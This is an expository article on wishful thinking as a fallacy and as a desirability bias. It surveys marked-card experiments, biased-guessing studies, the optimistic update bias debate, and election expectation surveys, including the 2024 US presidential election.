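# Wishful thinking and the desirability bias

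## What wishful thinking is: a fallacy and a bias

Wishful thinking is believing that something is true, or will happen, because one would like it to be so. The term covers both a fallacy and a suspected bias in forecasting, which people often confuse. The fallacy is offering a claim's appeal as a reason to accept it. If the bias exists, wanting an outcome makes a person think it more likely, even if they never give the wish as a reason and don't know it influenced them. A careful reader can spot the fallacy in an argument, but detecting the bias takes experiments, and psychologists have found it harder to demonstrate than common sense would suggest. Both come up wherever people make forecasts about things they have a stake in, from card games and elections to artificial intelligence, where optimists and pessimists accuse each other of wishful thinking.

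### Arguing from a wish

Written out, the argument from desire is very short:

- Premise: I want P to be true.
- Conclusion: P is true.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a reader who learns from a history book that Thomas Jefferson had slaves. He decides the book must be wrong, because Jefferson was the best president and it would be awful if he had owned slaves. To be valid, this argument needs the further premise that whatever the reader wants to be true is true. Nobody believes that premise, which is presumably why people seldom argue this way so openly.

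More often they appeal to consequences (*argumentum ad consequentiam*). The premise is that P, or believing P, would have good results, and the conclusion is again that P is true. The arguer need not mention a wish, but people generally want good results, so the two arguments tend to occur together. The Fallacy Files, a website on logical fallacies, uses Santa Claus as an example. Believing in him may make a child happy and well behaved, but this has no bearing on whether he exists. In *And then you are left holding the baby!*, the argumentation theorists van Eemeren and Garssen (2019) take another example from a history of the Second World War. After the German defeat at Stalingrad, a captured Luftwaffe navigator told Soviet officers that he and his comrades had to believe Germany would win, "or what is the use of going on with it?"

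Consequences are perfectly good reasons for doing things, and this makes the fallacy easy to miss. Van Eemeren and Garssen compare the two uses, roughly as follows:

| | Argument for an action | Argument for a factual claim |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | We should do X | X is true |
| Stated reason | X leads to Y, which is good | X leads to Y, which is good |
| Unstated premise | If an action leads to results like Y, we should do it | If a claim leads to results like Y, it is true |

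The left-hand premise is reasonable, at least when nothing else weighs against the action, because the point of acting is to get good results. Nothing supports the right-hand one. The belief that smoking causes lung cancer, another example from The Fallacy Files, frightens smokers, which is bad, but also gets some of them to quit, which is good. Whether the good outweighs the bad depends mostly on whether smoking does cause cancer. One therefore has to know whether the belief is true before weighing its consequences, and cannot use those consequences to determine whether it is true.

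The fallacy can also be mistaken for *reductio ad absurdum*, the valid method of refuting a claim by deriving something false from it. The argument that evolution cannot be right because it would make us descendants of apes, and genetics shows that we are not, is valid but has a false premise. It becomes wishful thinking if the only objection is that descent from apes is a horrible idea, which is no reason to think it false. Van Eemeren and Garssen point out that "absurd" can describe both objections, since it can mean "untrue" or "awful".

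They also ran a small experiment on disguises of this kind. Thirty-one adults with no training in argumentation theory read 35 short dialogues and rated the last contribution to each from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable). Open appeals to consequences, such as "the sun will never stop functioning, otherwise life on earth would become impossible", averaged 2.10. Disguised appeals, in which the speaker worded the claim ambiguously, averaged 3.13. One example said that rationality "cannot be seen as" a male property, because seeing it that way would give men an advantage in job applications. Sound arguments for an action averaged 5.58. Participants were thus somewhat more lenient towards the disguised appeals, but still rated them unreasonable on average. Some of this leniency may be justified, because the speaker could be recommending a way of talking, and consequences are relevant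 to that.

A reader of The Fallacy Files raised a better objection. An author who lists the social benefits of believing in creation may be arguing only that people *should believe* in it, and the benefits are relevant to that. The site's reply is that telling people to believe something ordinarily amounts to telling them it is true, and that this author had mixed the benefits into a list of supposed evidence. Both points seem right. Getting oneself to believe something is a kind of action, and it may have benefits. But those benefits do not make the belief any more likely to be true, so anyone judging how likely it is should ignore them.

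The one exception is when wanting an outcome, or believing in it, helps to bring it about. A runner who badly wants to win trains harder and so has a better chance. If a teacher tells some randomly chosen students that they will improve, they may do so, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as an example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. In such cases the wish or belief is ordinary evidence because it is one of the causes of the outcome, but only to the extent that it changes the chance of that outcome. The runner's wish therefore counts for less if rivals also want to win.

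### Bulverism, and when motive matters

A person who has learned to spot the argument from desire can easily make the opposite error of rejecting a claim because the person making it wants it to be true. The literary scholar and Christian writer C. S. Lewis attacked this habit in his essay *Bulverism*. He published a short version in a magazine in March 1941 and read a longer one to the Socratic Club in February 1944, according to a reader's bibliographical note under A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017). Lewis named the habit after an imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver heard his father maintain that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and heard his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver concluded that he could assume an opponent was wrong and explain how he came to be so silly, without refuting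 him.

Lewis answers with an example in which he does his accounts and concludes that he has a large sum in the bank, but someone suspects him of wishful thinking. Somebody has to check the figures to settle the matter, because studying his state of mind won't show whether he is right. His psychology becomes relevant only if the arithmetic is wrong, and then one may ask whether a wish contributed to the error.

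His targets were Freudians and Marxists, who traced their opponents' beliefs to complexes and class interests. He asks them whether all thoughts are tainted in this way or only some. If all are, Freudianism and Marxism are tainted too. If only some are, we need a way to tell which, and agreement with the thinker's wishes cannot be the test, because some of the things people wish for must be true. Both sides also have motives. The comfortable parson had a motive for assuring poor workers of a reward in heaven, the modern man has a motive for denying that the morality he rejects has an eternal basis, and each would have the same motive whichever of them was right.

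Later in the essay, Lewis goes further and says that a belief that can be explained by causes alone, without reasons, is "worthless". Even if he is right, this does not help the Bulverist much, because an unsupported belief can still be true. For example, a gambler who is sure he will win only because he needs the money is sometimes right.

But Lewis overstates his case when he says that one can *never* reach a conclusion by examining the believer's psychology. His example works because we can inspect the accounts, but often we have only someone's word. In a useful example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a fifteen-year-old presents an argument about Kepler's astronomy. Her age may weaken her standing as an authority, but we should judge her argument on the scientific evidence. Similarly, a believer's motive matters when we rely on testimony whose grounds we cannot check, but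 not when we can check the reasoning ourselves.

We can use simple probability to work out how much it matters. Suppose that a system, such as a bridge or a piece of software, is as likely to be safe as not, and that a neutral expert calls a system "safe" 95% of the time when it is safe and 20% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 safe systems and 100 unsafe ones, the expert will call 95 of the safe ones and 20 of the unsafe ones "safe". Since 95 of those 115 systems really are safe, hearing "safe" from this expert raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to about 83%.

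An expert who badly wants systems to pass might instead say "safe" about 98% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. There would then be 178 favourable verdicts, of which 98, or about 55%, would be correct. A "safe" verdict would still be evidence of safety, but very weak evidence. It would be evidence of danger only if the expert said "safe" more often about unsafe systems than about safe ones, and wanting a system to pass is no reason to expect that.

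In the same example, a warning from the motivated expert, who wants to give the all-clear, is almost as informative as one from the neutral expert. The motivated expert says "not safe" about 2 of the safe systems and 20 of the unsafe ones, so this answer lowers the chance that the system is safe to about 9%. The same answer from the neutral expert would lower it to about 6%.

In practice, we aren't given the 80% figure. Assuming it merely because the expert has a stake is guessing, and a hostile listener can guess any figure he likes. A record of past verdicts would be much better evidence. If the expert produces the test results, the listener can examine those and ignore the expert's motives.

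### The desirability bias

Whether wishes distort forecasts is an empirical question, and answering it requires a definition that can be tested in experiments. The psychologists Krizan and Windschitl give the standard definition in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). A desirability bias occurs when the desirability of an outcome *causes* a person to expect it more, or its undesirability causes the person to expect it less. They treat "desirability bias" as the more precise term for wishful thinking about the future, and they distinguish it from four things that people often mistake for it.

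Motivated reasoning is the wider phenomenon, in which motives influence judgments of any kind. For instance, a student who does badly on a test decides that it was a poor test. Krizan and Windschitl find the evidence for motivated reasoning compelling but doubt that it carries over automatically to forecasts. The student need not worry much about being proved wrong, but a forecaster has a reason to be careful because she knows the event will show whether she was right. In a later article, *Wishful Thinking about the Future* (2009), they add that people may lower their expectations to soften a possible disappointment, or may fear that voicing their hopes will jinx the result. So wanting something could sometimes make people less optimistic about it.

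Overoptimism is expecting a good outcome more than the evidence warrants, whatever the reason. A roulette player who has bet on black after a long run of red may think that black is due. He is too optimistic, but wanting to win isn't the cause, because he would make the same mistake even if he had not bet.

People tend to expect what they want, a correlation called the preference–expectation link. Voters, for example, tend to expect their own candidate to win. The wish may have produced the expectation. But some voters may have come to support a candidate because they already thought she would win, and others may have learned something about her, such as that she is thoughtful, that made them both like her and rate her chances highly. Krizan and Windschitl accept that one could in principle rule out these other explanations statistically, but they think it would be very hard, because researchers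 would have to control for what each voter had learned as well as how much.

Exaggerated control is a mistake about one's own powers. A runner who wants to win can reasonably count on her extra training, but she makes this mistake if she overestimates how much it will help. A bride and groom who think rain is less likely because they want a dry wedding day make a different mistake, since they can't influence the weather. Researchers on the desirability bias have mostly studied outcomes like this, where a wish gives no legitimate reason to raise one's expectations.

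The evidence therefore has to come from studies in which the researcher varies how desirable the outcome is, ideally at random. For example, a researcher could flip a coin for each spectator at a match between a red team and a blue team. Spectators who get heads receive $20 if red wins, and those who get tails receive $20 if blue wins. The two groups then differ only by chance in their knowledge of the teams, temperament, and prior expectations. If the spectators offered money for a red win expect one more than the others do, beyond what chance would produce, the money explains the difference. If the spectators had chosen their own bets, the same difference would be very weak evidence of wishful thinking, because people bet on teams they already expect to win.

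The question the researcher asks also matters. An outcome prediction is a statement of which outcome will happen, such as "the red team will win". A likelihood judgment is an estimate of how probable an outcome is, given as a number ("60%") or in words ("fairly likely"). A spectator who thinks a match is even still has to name a team when asked for a prediction, and she may name the one she hopes will win while still putting its chances at 50%. Krizan and Windschitl's 2007 review found that in games of chance, desire affected the two kinds of answer very differently.

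### Do people recommend optimism?

The word "optimistic" is similarly ambiguous. Earlier research had suggested that people think it better to be optimistic about an uncertain event than to be accurate, which seems to show that they endorse wishful thinking. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Do People Prescribe Optimism, Overoptimism, or Neither?*, suspected that this result depended on the wording. In three studies with a total of 663 students, they described people who were hoping for an award for a paper, a successful operation or a business success, and who could do little or nothing more to influence the outcome. The students then rated what attitude the person should take on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, where zero meant accuracy or realism.

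In the first study, half the students answered the older question, whether it would be best to be optimistic or pessimistic, and averaged 0.37, on the optimistic side. The other half answered a new question, whether the person should underestimate or overestimate the likelihood of success, and averaged −0.23. Optimism was the most common answer to the older question (53%), but only 20% of answers to the new question favoured overestimating.

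The second study tested whether the contrast was between feeling and thinking, and found that it was not. Students recommended *feeling* optimistic (0.43) and *thinking* optimistically (0.31) to much the same degree. In the third study, every student answered both a question about feeling and one about estimating, and the contrast reappeared (0.34 for feeling, −0.24 for estimating). Of the 208 students, 151 recommended both optimism and an accurate or low estimate for at least one scenario.

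So people who advocate optimism are mostly not recommending that anyone overestimate the odds of a good outcome. The evidence for a lean towards underestimating is weaker. The lean was only about a quarter of a step on the scale, the students were all University of Iowa undergraduates, and in the surgery scenario the recommended estimate was almost exactly accurate both times. Miller and colleagues asked what other people ought to believe, and someone can sincerely recommend accurate estimates but still make biased ones herself.

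## Card draws and staged contests: predictions against probabilities

### The marked-card experiment

Psychologists have most often used decks of cards to test whether people's forecasts are biased. In a marked-card experiment, the experimenter tells a participant how many cards in a deck are marked, and whether drawing one will win or lose her something. The participant then says whether she expects to draw a marked card. She knows the odds and cannot influence the draw, so what she stands to win or lose should not affect her answer.

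Marks ran an early version with children in 1951, which Krizan and Windschitl describe in their review. She used packs with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% picture cards. Drawing a picture won the child a point in some packs and lost one in others. Before each draw, Marks asked what the child really believed would happen. At every proportion, considerably more children expected a picture when it would win a point than when it would lose one. When the chance of a picture was only 10%, almost half expected one if it won a point, and none did if it lost one.

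Irwin repeated the experiment with undergraduates in 1953 and found a much smaller effect. Across all the decks, 61% expected a marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points. Age may partly explain the difference. Morgan's graduate thesis, *Against The Odds* (2016), also found a stronger bias in four- and five-year-olds than in adults, and the adults showed none when they stood to lose something.

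In 1954 the psychologist Rotter objected that a prize might change only what people say they expect. Someone who loses nothing by a wrong answer has no need to separate what she expects from what she hopes. Later experimenters therefore urged participants to be accurate or paid them for correct predictions, and the bias remained. This only partly answers Rotter, because the bias tended to be largest in decks with equal numbers of marked and unmarked cards. With such a deck, either prediction is equally likely to be correct, so participants can name the card they hope for without lowering their chance of being right.

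In three of four betting studies, people staked more on the cards they wanted. This may not show that they thought those cards more likely, even though bets look like a better test of belief. Krizan and Windschitl point out that a person who will lose money if a marked card comes up may dislike betting on it, whatever she thinks of its chances.

### The 2007 review

Krizan and Windschitl included only studies in which researchers varied how desirable an outcome was and participants, who had no real control over the outcome, forecast it with a prediction, a likelihood judgment or a bet. Seventeen reports qualified. The averages below leave out Marks's study, which had by far the largest effect and was the only one with children.

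| Setting | Type of answer | Samples | People | Average effect of desire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games of chance | Outcome prediction | 12 | 841 | Odds ratio 2.26 |
| Games of chance | Likelihood judgment | 9 | 286 | g = 0.01 |
| More natural settings | Likelihood judgment | 5 | 409 | g = 0.20 |

An odds ratio compares the odds that people predict an outcome when they want it with the odds when they don't. Suppose 40 of 100 people predict a marked card when drawing it would lose them money, and 60 of 100 do when it would win them money. The odds of predicting it rise from 40:60 to 60:40, a ratio of 2.25, almost exactly the average in the review. A ratio of 1 would mean that the money made no difference.

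The other measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average answers divided by the standard deviation of the individual answers, which is how widely they vary. If people's estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a g of 0.20 would mean that wanting the outcome raised the average estimate by 4 points, and a g of 0.01 would mean that it raised the average by 0.2 points.

In games of chance, a prize made people much more likely to predict a card but did not change how probable they said it was. This fits Rotter's suspicion that people were expressing hopes. Bar-Hillel and Budescu had suggested another explanation, that someone who has just heard that half the cards are marked can simply repeat "50%". The card games are therefore weak evidence about forecasts where people aren't told the odds.

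The studies in more natural settings avoid this problem, but there were few of them and their results varied. Price assigned people arbitrarily to two teams for a dart-throwing contest, and people rated their own team's chances 3 to 10 percentage points higher than their opponents did. Klein offered people $15 if a particular competitor won a dot-estimation contest. The money raised their estimates of that competitor's chances only if they had already seen a competitor win the first round. In Krizan and Windschitl's own trivia contest, people were too optimistic about their teammate's chances on easy topics and too pessimistic on hard ones, with no overall bias towards the teammate. Effects in the five samples ranged from −0.21 to 1.30, so the average of 0.20 does not reliably predict the effect in any one situation.

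### Hopeful guesses

Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) suggested in *The desirability bias in predictions* that wishes affect predictions but not probabilities because people often assess the odds realistically and then, when they have to guess, guess the outcome they want. A guess here is a prediction that seems largely arbitrary to the person making it. A participant who knows that only four of the ten cards in a deck are marked can still guess that a marked one will come up without contradicting herself, since that will happen 40% of the time.

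There were three alternatives to this "biased-guessing" account. The experimenter, who in earlier studies knew which cards paid, might have revealed the hoped-for answer by tone of voice. Wanting a card might make a chance of "4 out of 10" seem larger. Or people might read the number correctly but require a lower probability to predict a desired card than an undesired one, so that 40% is enough only for the desired card.

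To rule out the experimenter's influence, Windschitl and colleagues had a computer show each student privately what a card was worth and record the prediction, and the bias still appeared. They also tried trivia questions, such as whether a whale or a lion makes a louder noise, and used money to make people hope that a particular answer was correct. If people set a lower bar for desired answers, the bias should have appeared here too, but it was not significant overall and appeared only on questions that the researchers had made so hard that people could do little but guess.

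According to the 2010 account, probability judgments avoid the bias because a continuous scale leaves no room for an arbitrary guess. Park, Windschitl and colleagues, in *People Express More Bias in Their Predictions than in Their Likelihood Judgments*, tested this by offering the same two answers, red or white, for both predictions and likelihood judgments. They assigned each of 269 students a team by coin flip and promised them a candy bar if that team won. The students then watched about six minutes of a college basketball game. The video stopped with ten seconds left, when the red team was a point ahead and the white team had the ball. Of the students who said which team *would* win, 75.4% named their own. Of those who said which team was *more likely* to win, 48.9% did, about the share expected if the candy bar had no influence.

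Nearly all of this difference came from students with the white team, which most viewers thought was in the weaker position. Of these, 74.1% predicted a white win when asked for a prediction, but only 31.1% of those asked the other question called white the likelier winner. Logically, the two questions should get the same answer. (Different students answered them, so the study did not catch any individual in a contradiction.)

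Park and colleagues conclude that the question matters more than the response scale, and that people take "Who will win?" to leave some room for a hunch but "Who is more likely to win?" as a request to assess the evidence. When the researchers asked 101 people how the two questions came across, the answers differed modestly in this direction. On a five-point scale from assessment to hunch, "Who will win?" scored 3.34 and "Who is more likely to win?" scored 2.88.

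Their later study of an obstacle race shows that desirability can also bias likelihood judgments. Each student was assigned one of the two leading runners, and the winner determined whether the student's next task was appealing or tedious. Among students assigned the runner in second place, 82.3% predicted that he would win, compared with 17.4% of those assigned the leader, a gap of 65 percentage points. The students were not given a probability they could repeat, and when asked which runner was more likely to win, 44.2% and 15.3% chose the second-place runner, a gap of 29 points.

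The biased-guessing account also implies that randomness should increase the bias, because it gives people an excuse to guess. Windschitl, Miller and colleagues, in *The Desirability Bias in Predictions under Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested this with events whose odds the participants had to work out for themselves. (Aleatory uncertainty comes from chance, epistemic uncertainty from missing knowledge.) In the first study, 53 students inspected pairs of toy cars, one from a blue team and one from a yellow team, and predicted which would win a race. Students earned points towards a snack when their own team won. When the cars looked equally fast, students predicted a yellow win 75% of the time if yellow was their team and 43% if it was not. When the blue car looked faster, the figures were 10% and 2%.

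Bumps and obstacles on the track made the races more random, as the students recognised, but did not significantly change the bias. In another game, in which robots competed to find grids with the most squares of a given colour, randomness strengthened the bias only slightly. Across all the studies, the average effect of desire was large by the usual standards, at d = 1.11 (d is on much the same scale as g). So the bias in predictions extends well beyond card games, and people don't need randomness to justify it. It is less clear whether the students also believed their own cars had better chances, since all but one of these studies asked only for predictions.

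Much of this newer work comes from Windschitl's group at the University of Iowa, and the prizes were mostly trivial. Several laboratories have replicated the marked-card result, but the finding that people answer prediction and probability questions differently when they haven't been told the odds would be more secure if other laboratories replicated it too.

### Choosing and reading the evidence

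In most of these experiments, the researchers decided what evidence people saw. In ordinary life, people choose much of it themselves, so their wishes can also affect which evidence they see. In *Why so confident?* (Windschitl, Scherer and colleagues, 2013), participants predicted unfamiliar outcomes and then chose further information to read. They favoured material that supported their predictions, and became more confident as a result. Two further studies used money to make a randomly chosen outcome desirable or undesirable. People tended to select information supporting the outcome when they wanted it, and selected less of it when they did not. This bias in selection was linked to how likely they then judged the outcome to be.

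Here a wish seems to have affected stated probabilities through what people read. In *Hope to be right*, Scherer, Windschitl and Smith also found that people seek confirming information even after making arbitrary predictions, apparently because they look forward to being right. Together, these results suggest that a hopeful guess might become a confident belief once the guesser starts reading, though this is an inference from separate experiments.

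A wish might also change how people interpret evidence they did not select. Strueder, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The cognitive mechanisms behind wishful predictions*, looked for this effect with a drift-diffusion model, which describes mathematically how people choose between two answers. In the model, a person adds up noisy evidence and answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for each answer. A wish could move the starting point closer to the desired answer's threshold, so that the person needs less evidence to choose it. It could also lead the person to count ambiguous evidence in favour of that answer. Both make desired answers more common, but they affect response times differently. The shifted starting point matters most for quick answers, while the biased counting has an effect for as long as the person deliberates.

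The 147 participants looked at grids of two colours and predicted the colour of a randomly selected square, with some colours more desirable than others. Strueder and colleagues found both effects. This fits poorly with the biased-guessing account, on which people mostly assess evidence realistically and only then guess hopefully (Windschitl, who helped propose that account, also co-authored this study). The two can be partly reconciled, because people who judge a mix of colours by eye have more room to see what they hope to see than people who read "4 out of 10".

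*Optimistic Predictions Under Uncertainty*, a preprint, reports three studies in which participants again predicted the colour of a square. Some had to uncover the grid themselves, while others saw all of it at once. Those who searched looked more often for evidence of the colour they wanted. Their predictions were no more biased than those of people who saw the whole grid, even though a slanted search could add to any slant in how they read the evidence. The reason seems to be that the bias was smaller among people who searched for longer.

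These results don't show that making people search longer would remove the bias, because participants decided for themselves when to stop. The follow-up studies suggest selective stopping as one possible explanation. If people stop as soon as the early squares favour the colour they want, short searches will mostly end in hopeful predictions. Long searches will include many people whose early squares were discouraging, and who might have made a less hopeful prediction anyway. The other proposed explanation is effort justification, which perhaps means that people who have worked to collect evidence are more inclined to use it.

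### Good news and bad news

In 2011, Sharot, Korn and Dolan reported that people revise their expectations more readily after good news than after bad. *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) describes the standard version of their task. Participants estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as an illness or a robbery. After each estimate they see how common the misfortune is among people like them, and later they estimate their own chances again. A figure of 30% is good news for someone who first said 40% and bad news for someone who first said 20%. On average, people move their estimates further towards the figure they saw when it was good news.

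Jefferson, Bortolotti and Kuzmanovic (2017) write in *What is unrealistic optimism?* that formal theories of learning imply that how much people revise a belief should depend on how wrong they were, not on whether they like the correction. According to *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias for Estimating Self-Risk*, Eil and Rao found a similar asymmetry when people learned how their intelligence and looks compared with those of others.

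Shah, Harris, Hahn and colleagues objected in 2016 that the method can produce this pattern even when people are unbiased. For one thing, researchers may misclassify the news. Suppose a man puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% but thinks the average person's is 40%. He then learns that the average is 30%. The researchers count this as bad news because 30% is higher than his own 10%, but to him it is good news because robbery is less common than he thought.

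A second problem remains even if the researchers classify the news correctly. Suppose two people each have good reason to believe that their odds of getting a disease are half the average person's. The first thinks the average risk is 40%, which makes her own risk 25%. The second thinks the average is 20%, which makes his own about 11%. Both then learn that the average is 30%, so both should now put their own risk at about 18%. Her estimate moves 7.4 percentage points on good news and his moves 6.5 on bad news, though they were equally wrong about the average and both reasoned correctly. If their odds had been double the average, the bad news would have produced the larger change.

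Shah and colleagues also tested pleasant events. Good news about a misfortune always means a lower probability, so people who simply found it easier to revise downwards would look like optimists. For pleasant events, where good news means a higher probability, the study found the opposite pattern. People revised their estimates more after bad news, which is hard to explain by wishful thinking.

Garrett and Sharot replied to each point. Two earlier studies had asked people what they thought the average risk was and used their answers to classify the news, and the asymmetry persisted. Jefferson and colleagues report the same result from an experiment by Kuzmanovic and Rigoux. Shah and colleagues had simulated perfect reasoners who mostly put their own odds below the average, typically at 0.7 times the average. Garrett and Sharot calculated an average ratio of 1.12 among 32 real participants,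 which was not reliably different from 1. At a ratio of 1, the asymmetry in perfect reasoners disappears. The real participants also departed further from perfect reasoning after bad news than after good.

Garrett and Sharot argued that, for pleasant events, their critics had used invented statistics and too many low percentages. When most of the true figures are low, people who overestimate have further to revise their estimates than people who underestimate. Garrett and Sharot showed this by simulating participants who had no wishes and revised their estimates by random amounts. With the critics' percentages, every simulated experiment showed a false bias, optimistic for misfortunes and pessimistic for pleasant events. With percentages centred on the middle of the scale, only about 5% did. They then ran a new experiment with such percentages, using everyday events that might happen in the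 next month, and found that for both misfortunes and pleasant events, people revised their estimates more after good news. The simulation supports the critics' general point that the method can produce a false bias, but the new experiment suggests that the method doesn't fully explain the bias.

The dispute has since moved to neutral events, such as buying laundry detergent, for which neither a higher nor a lower probability is good news. In 2022, Burton and colleagues reported that people revised their estimates further downwards than upwards for these events too, which would mean that the asymmetry has nothing to do with desire. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, repeated the test with 100 people and more evenly spread percentages, and found practically no difference between the two directions (p = 0.74). They add that the effect was not significant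 in three of four supplementary analyses of Burton and colleagues' own pooled data. This argument is weaker, because all three results came close to significance (p = 0.06 or 0.07). The new experiment is better evidence that wishes matter here, although Garrett and Sharot did not preregister it and have defended that view for years.

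## Elections, football and money: wishful thinking when errors cost something

### What a voter learns from her own vote

Before the US presidential election of 1932, the psychologist S. P. Hayes asked voters whom they supported and who they thought would win. Hayes found that 93% of Franklin Roosevelt's supporters expected Roosevelt to win, and 73% of Herbert Hoover's supporters expected Hoover to win. Roosevelt won by a landslide. Researchers have found the same link between preference and expectation in many elections since. In the elections from 1952 to 1980, about 80% of Americans expected their own candidate to win.

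The link looks like wishful thinking, but unbiased voters could show it too. Suppose a voter knows nothing about a two-candidate race except how she will vote herself, and thinks every possible split of the vote equally likely. Her own vote is then a poll of one person, and Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, tells her what to make of it. Let v be the share of voters who support her candidate. A voter picked at random supports him with probability v, so her own support makes large values of v more likely than small ones, in proportion to v. The probability density, which was the same for every v, becomes 2v (the 2 keeps the total probability at 1). The probability that he has a majority is the area under this density between ½ and 1:

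P(v > ½) = 1² − (½)² = ¾

She should therefore put her candidate's chances at 75%, and a supporter of his rival, reasoning the same way, should put the rival's at 75%. If a pollster asked them all who would win, every voter would name her own candidate, which is a stronger link between preference and prediction than Hayes found.

Real voters know that elections are usually closer than this. If a voter thinks her candidate's share is equally likely to be anything from 40% to 60%, the same calculation gives her candidate only a 55% chance of winning. But voters also have some idea of how other people will vote.

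The economists Rothschild and Wolfers (2012) modeled this in *Forecasting Elections*. In the simplest version, each voter counts her own vote and those of ten other people, and expects the candidate with more support among the eleven to win. Her own candidate therefore needs only five of the other ten votes. In an evenly split electorate, this happens about 62% of the time, so about 62% of voters expect their own side to win. A fuller version allows for news that everyone shares and for friends who vote alike, which makes each friend's vote less informative. In this version, voters answer as if they had polled twenty friends, and about 58% expect their own candidate to win an even race.

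The actual link was stronger. In the surveys Rothschild and Wolfers used, 71% of people expected their own candidate to win their state. Democrats were typically about 40 percentage points more likely than Republicans to expect a Democratic win, and the model explains about half of that gap. Wishful thinking may explain some of the rest, but voters may also forget how much their friends resemble them, which can happen without wishful thinking. Hayes recognized this problem in 1936, when he wrote that the link might be "merely a case of over-subjection to a strictly limited mass of data".

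### Asking who will win

If voters' expectations draw on what they know about their friends, asking people who will win should forecast elections better than asking how they will vote. Rothschild and Wolfers compared the two questions in 345 state races from ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008, using answers from the same people. The candidate most respondents expected to win won 279 races (81%), while the candidate most of them intended to vote for won 239 (69%).

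The average sample was only 38 people per state, which favours the expectation question, because having each person also report on her friends adds a lot to such a small sample. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, most with around 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, the expectation question still did better, picking 83% of winners against 76%. More than 180 days before, it did worse (48% against 63%). PollyVote, an election-forecasting project, reports on its page *US 2024 -> Expectations* that expectation surveys before the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012 predicted vote shares with 51% less error than ordinary polls.

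Voters could be biased and still produce this record. Democrats and Republicans who overrate their own candidates pull the average in opposite directions, so the average can be accurate even if nearly every answer is slanted.

Asking people who they expected to win failed to predict the 2024 presidential election. In the last expectation survey by Sabato's Crystal Ball, a political forecasting publication at the University of Virginia, about a month before the election, 55% expected Kamala Harris to win and 42% expected Donald Trump to. Until then, whenever more than half of respondents had expected the same candidate to win, that candidate had won, in a record going back to 1956, as Jackson reported in *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for* (2024). In the national Marquette Law School Poll (2024), 53% expected Harris to win and 47% expected Trump to. In Marquette's poll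 of Wisconsin, which Trump won, 45% expected Harris to win the presidency, 37% expected Trump to, and 17% didn't know. Researchers at the University of Illinois Springfield asked 2,000 people to predict the electoral votes, and the median answers also had Harris winning, as they reported in NPR Illinois' *Your 'Citizen Forecast' calls the presidential race for* (2024).

Ordinary polls did better in 2024. The American Association for Public Opinion Research concluded in its *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) that they had been largely accurate in showing a close race.

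Wishful thinking doesn't explain the 2024 miss very well. The candidates had roughly equal numbers of supporters, so if both sides' wishes had been equally strong, the expectation surveys would have come out near an even split. Shared information is a likelier cause. The Springfield researchers listed seven published forecasts from the end of September, all of which gave Harris a narrow majority of electoral votes. People who had picked up this consensus would have repeated its error, whichever candidate they supported.

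### Do preferences change expectations?

Researchers cannot assign voters a favourite candidate by coin flip, as Park and colleagues did with basketball teams. The next best method is to question the same people repeatedly and see whether changes in preference come before or after changes in expectation. In *Wishful Thinking in the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Krizan, Miller and Johar (2010) questioned uncommitted young voters four times in the month before the vote. Preferences shaped later expectations, but not the reverse. The effect was larger among those who identified more strongly with a party, and it held after the researchers allowed for how popular people thought the candidates were.

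This is good evidence against a bandwagon effect, in which people come to support whoever they expect to win, but weaker evidence that wanting a candidate to win made people expect it. For example, new friends on a campaign might quickly lead a student to like its candidate, but lead her to expect him to win only after she has spent weeks with them.

Voters may also be stating hopes rather than beliefs, as Rotter suspected of card players. On the day before the 2020 election, psychologists offered online participants $1 for correctly predicting the winner. Among the 329 who preferred one of the candidates, 86% of Joe Biden's supporters and 82% of Trump's predicted that their own candidate would win. The participants also estimated each candidate's chances. Their preferences correlated almost as strongly with these estimates (0.63) as with their predictions of the winner (0.69), unlike in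 the card games, where players had been told the odds.

The psychologists also asked two-thirds of the participants to imagine how the election looked to someone with the opposite preference. In an earlier study of the 2016 election, which did not pay participants for accuracy, this exercise had weakened the link between preferences and expectations. In 2020 it had no detectable effect, and a statistical test suggested that any effect was less than a third as large as before. Half of those who did the exercise also had to say who the person they imagined would expect to win. Among Biden's supporters, 93% said that a Trump supporter would predict a Trump win, and 74% of Trump's supporters said that a Biden supporter would predict a Biden win. Most people therefore knew that preferences and expectations go together in others, but still went on to make predictions that matched their own preferences.

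Since every participant could earn the dollar, we can't tell from the study whether the money made any difference. A dollar is also a small reward. The remaining link may reflect differences in participants' information as well as in their wishes.

A British survey suggests that wanting a party to win is not enough to make people expect it to win. Barnfield and Johns (2025), in *Hope, Optimism, and Expectations for the Political Future*, surveyed 1,697 adults in March 2023, when Labour was far ahead of the governing Conservatives in the polls. They measured optimism and hope, which psychologists treat as separate traits. Optimism is a general belief that things will turn out well, whatever one does. Hope is the belief that one can find ways to reach one's goals, and the drive to pursue them. Participants said which of the two parties they wanted to win and rated each party's chance of a majority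 from 0 to 10.

Hope made a large difference to how far people favoured their own party's chances, but optimism made no detectable difference. The least hopeful supporters of both parties agreed that a Labour majority was slightly more likely than a Conservative one. Among the most hopeful, Labour supporters rated their party's chances 5.3 points above the Conservatives', while Conservative supporters saw little difference between the two parties' chances. These figures come from the 425 people who had not seen a poll or an expert's comment immediately beforehand. The pattern was the same in the whole sample.

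The figure for the least hopeful deserves some caution, because it depends heavily on the assumption that the effect of hope is linear. Hope scores averaged 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so very few people were near the bottom. Barnfield and Johns suggest that hopeful partisans see the election as a joint effort that they are part of. If so, some of the apparent wishful thinking about elections may come from partisans overestimating their control, since one supporter's effort hardly changes the result.

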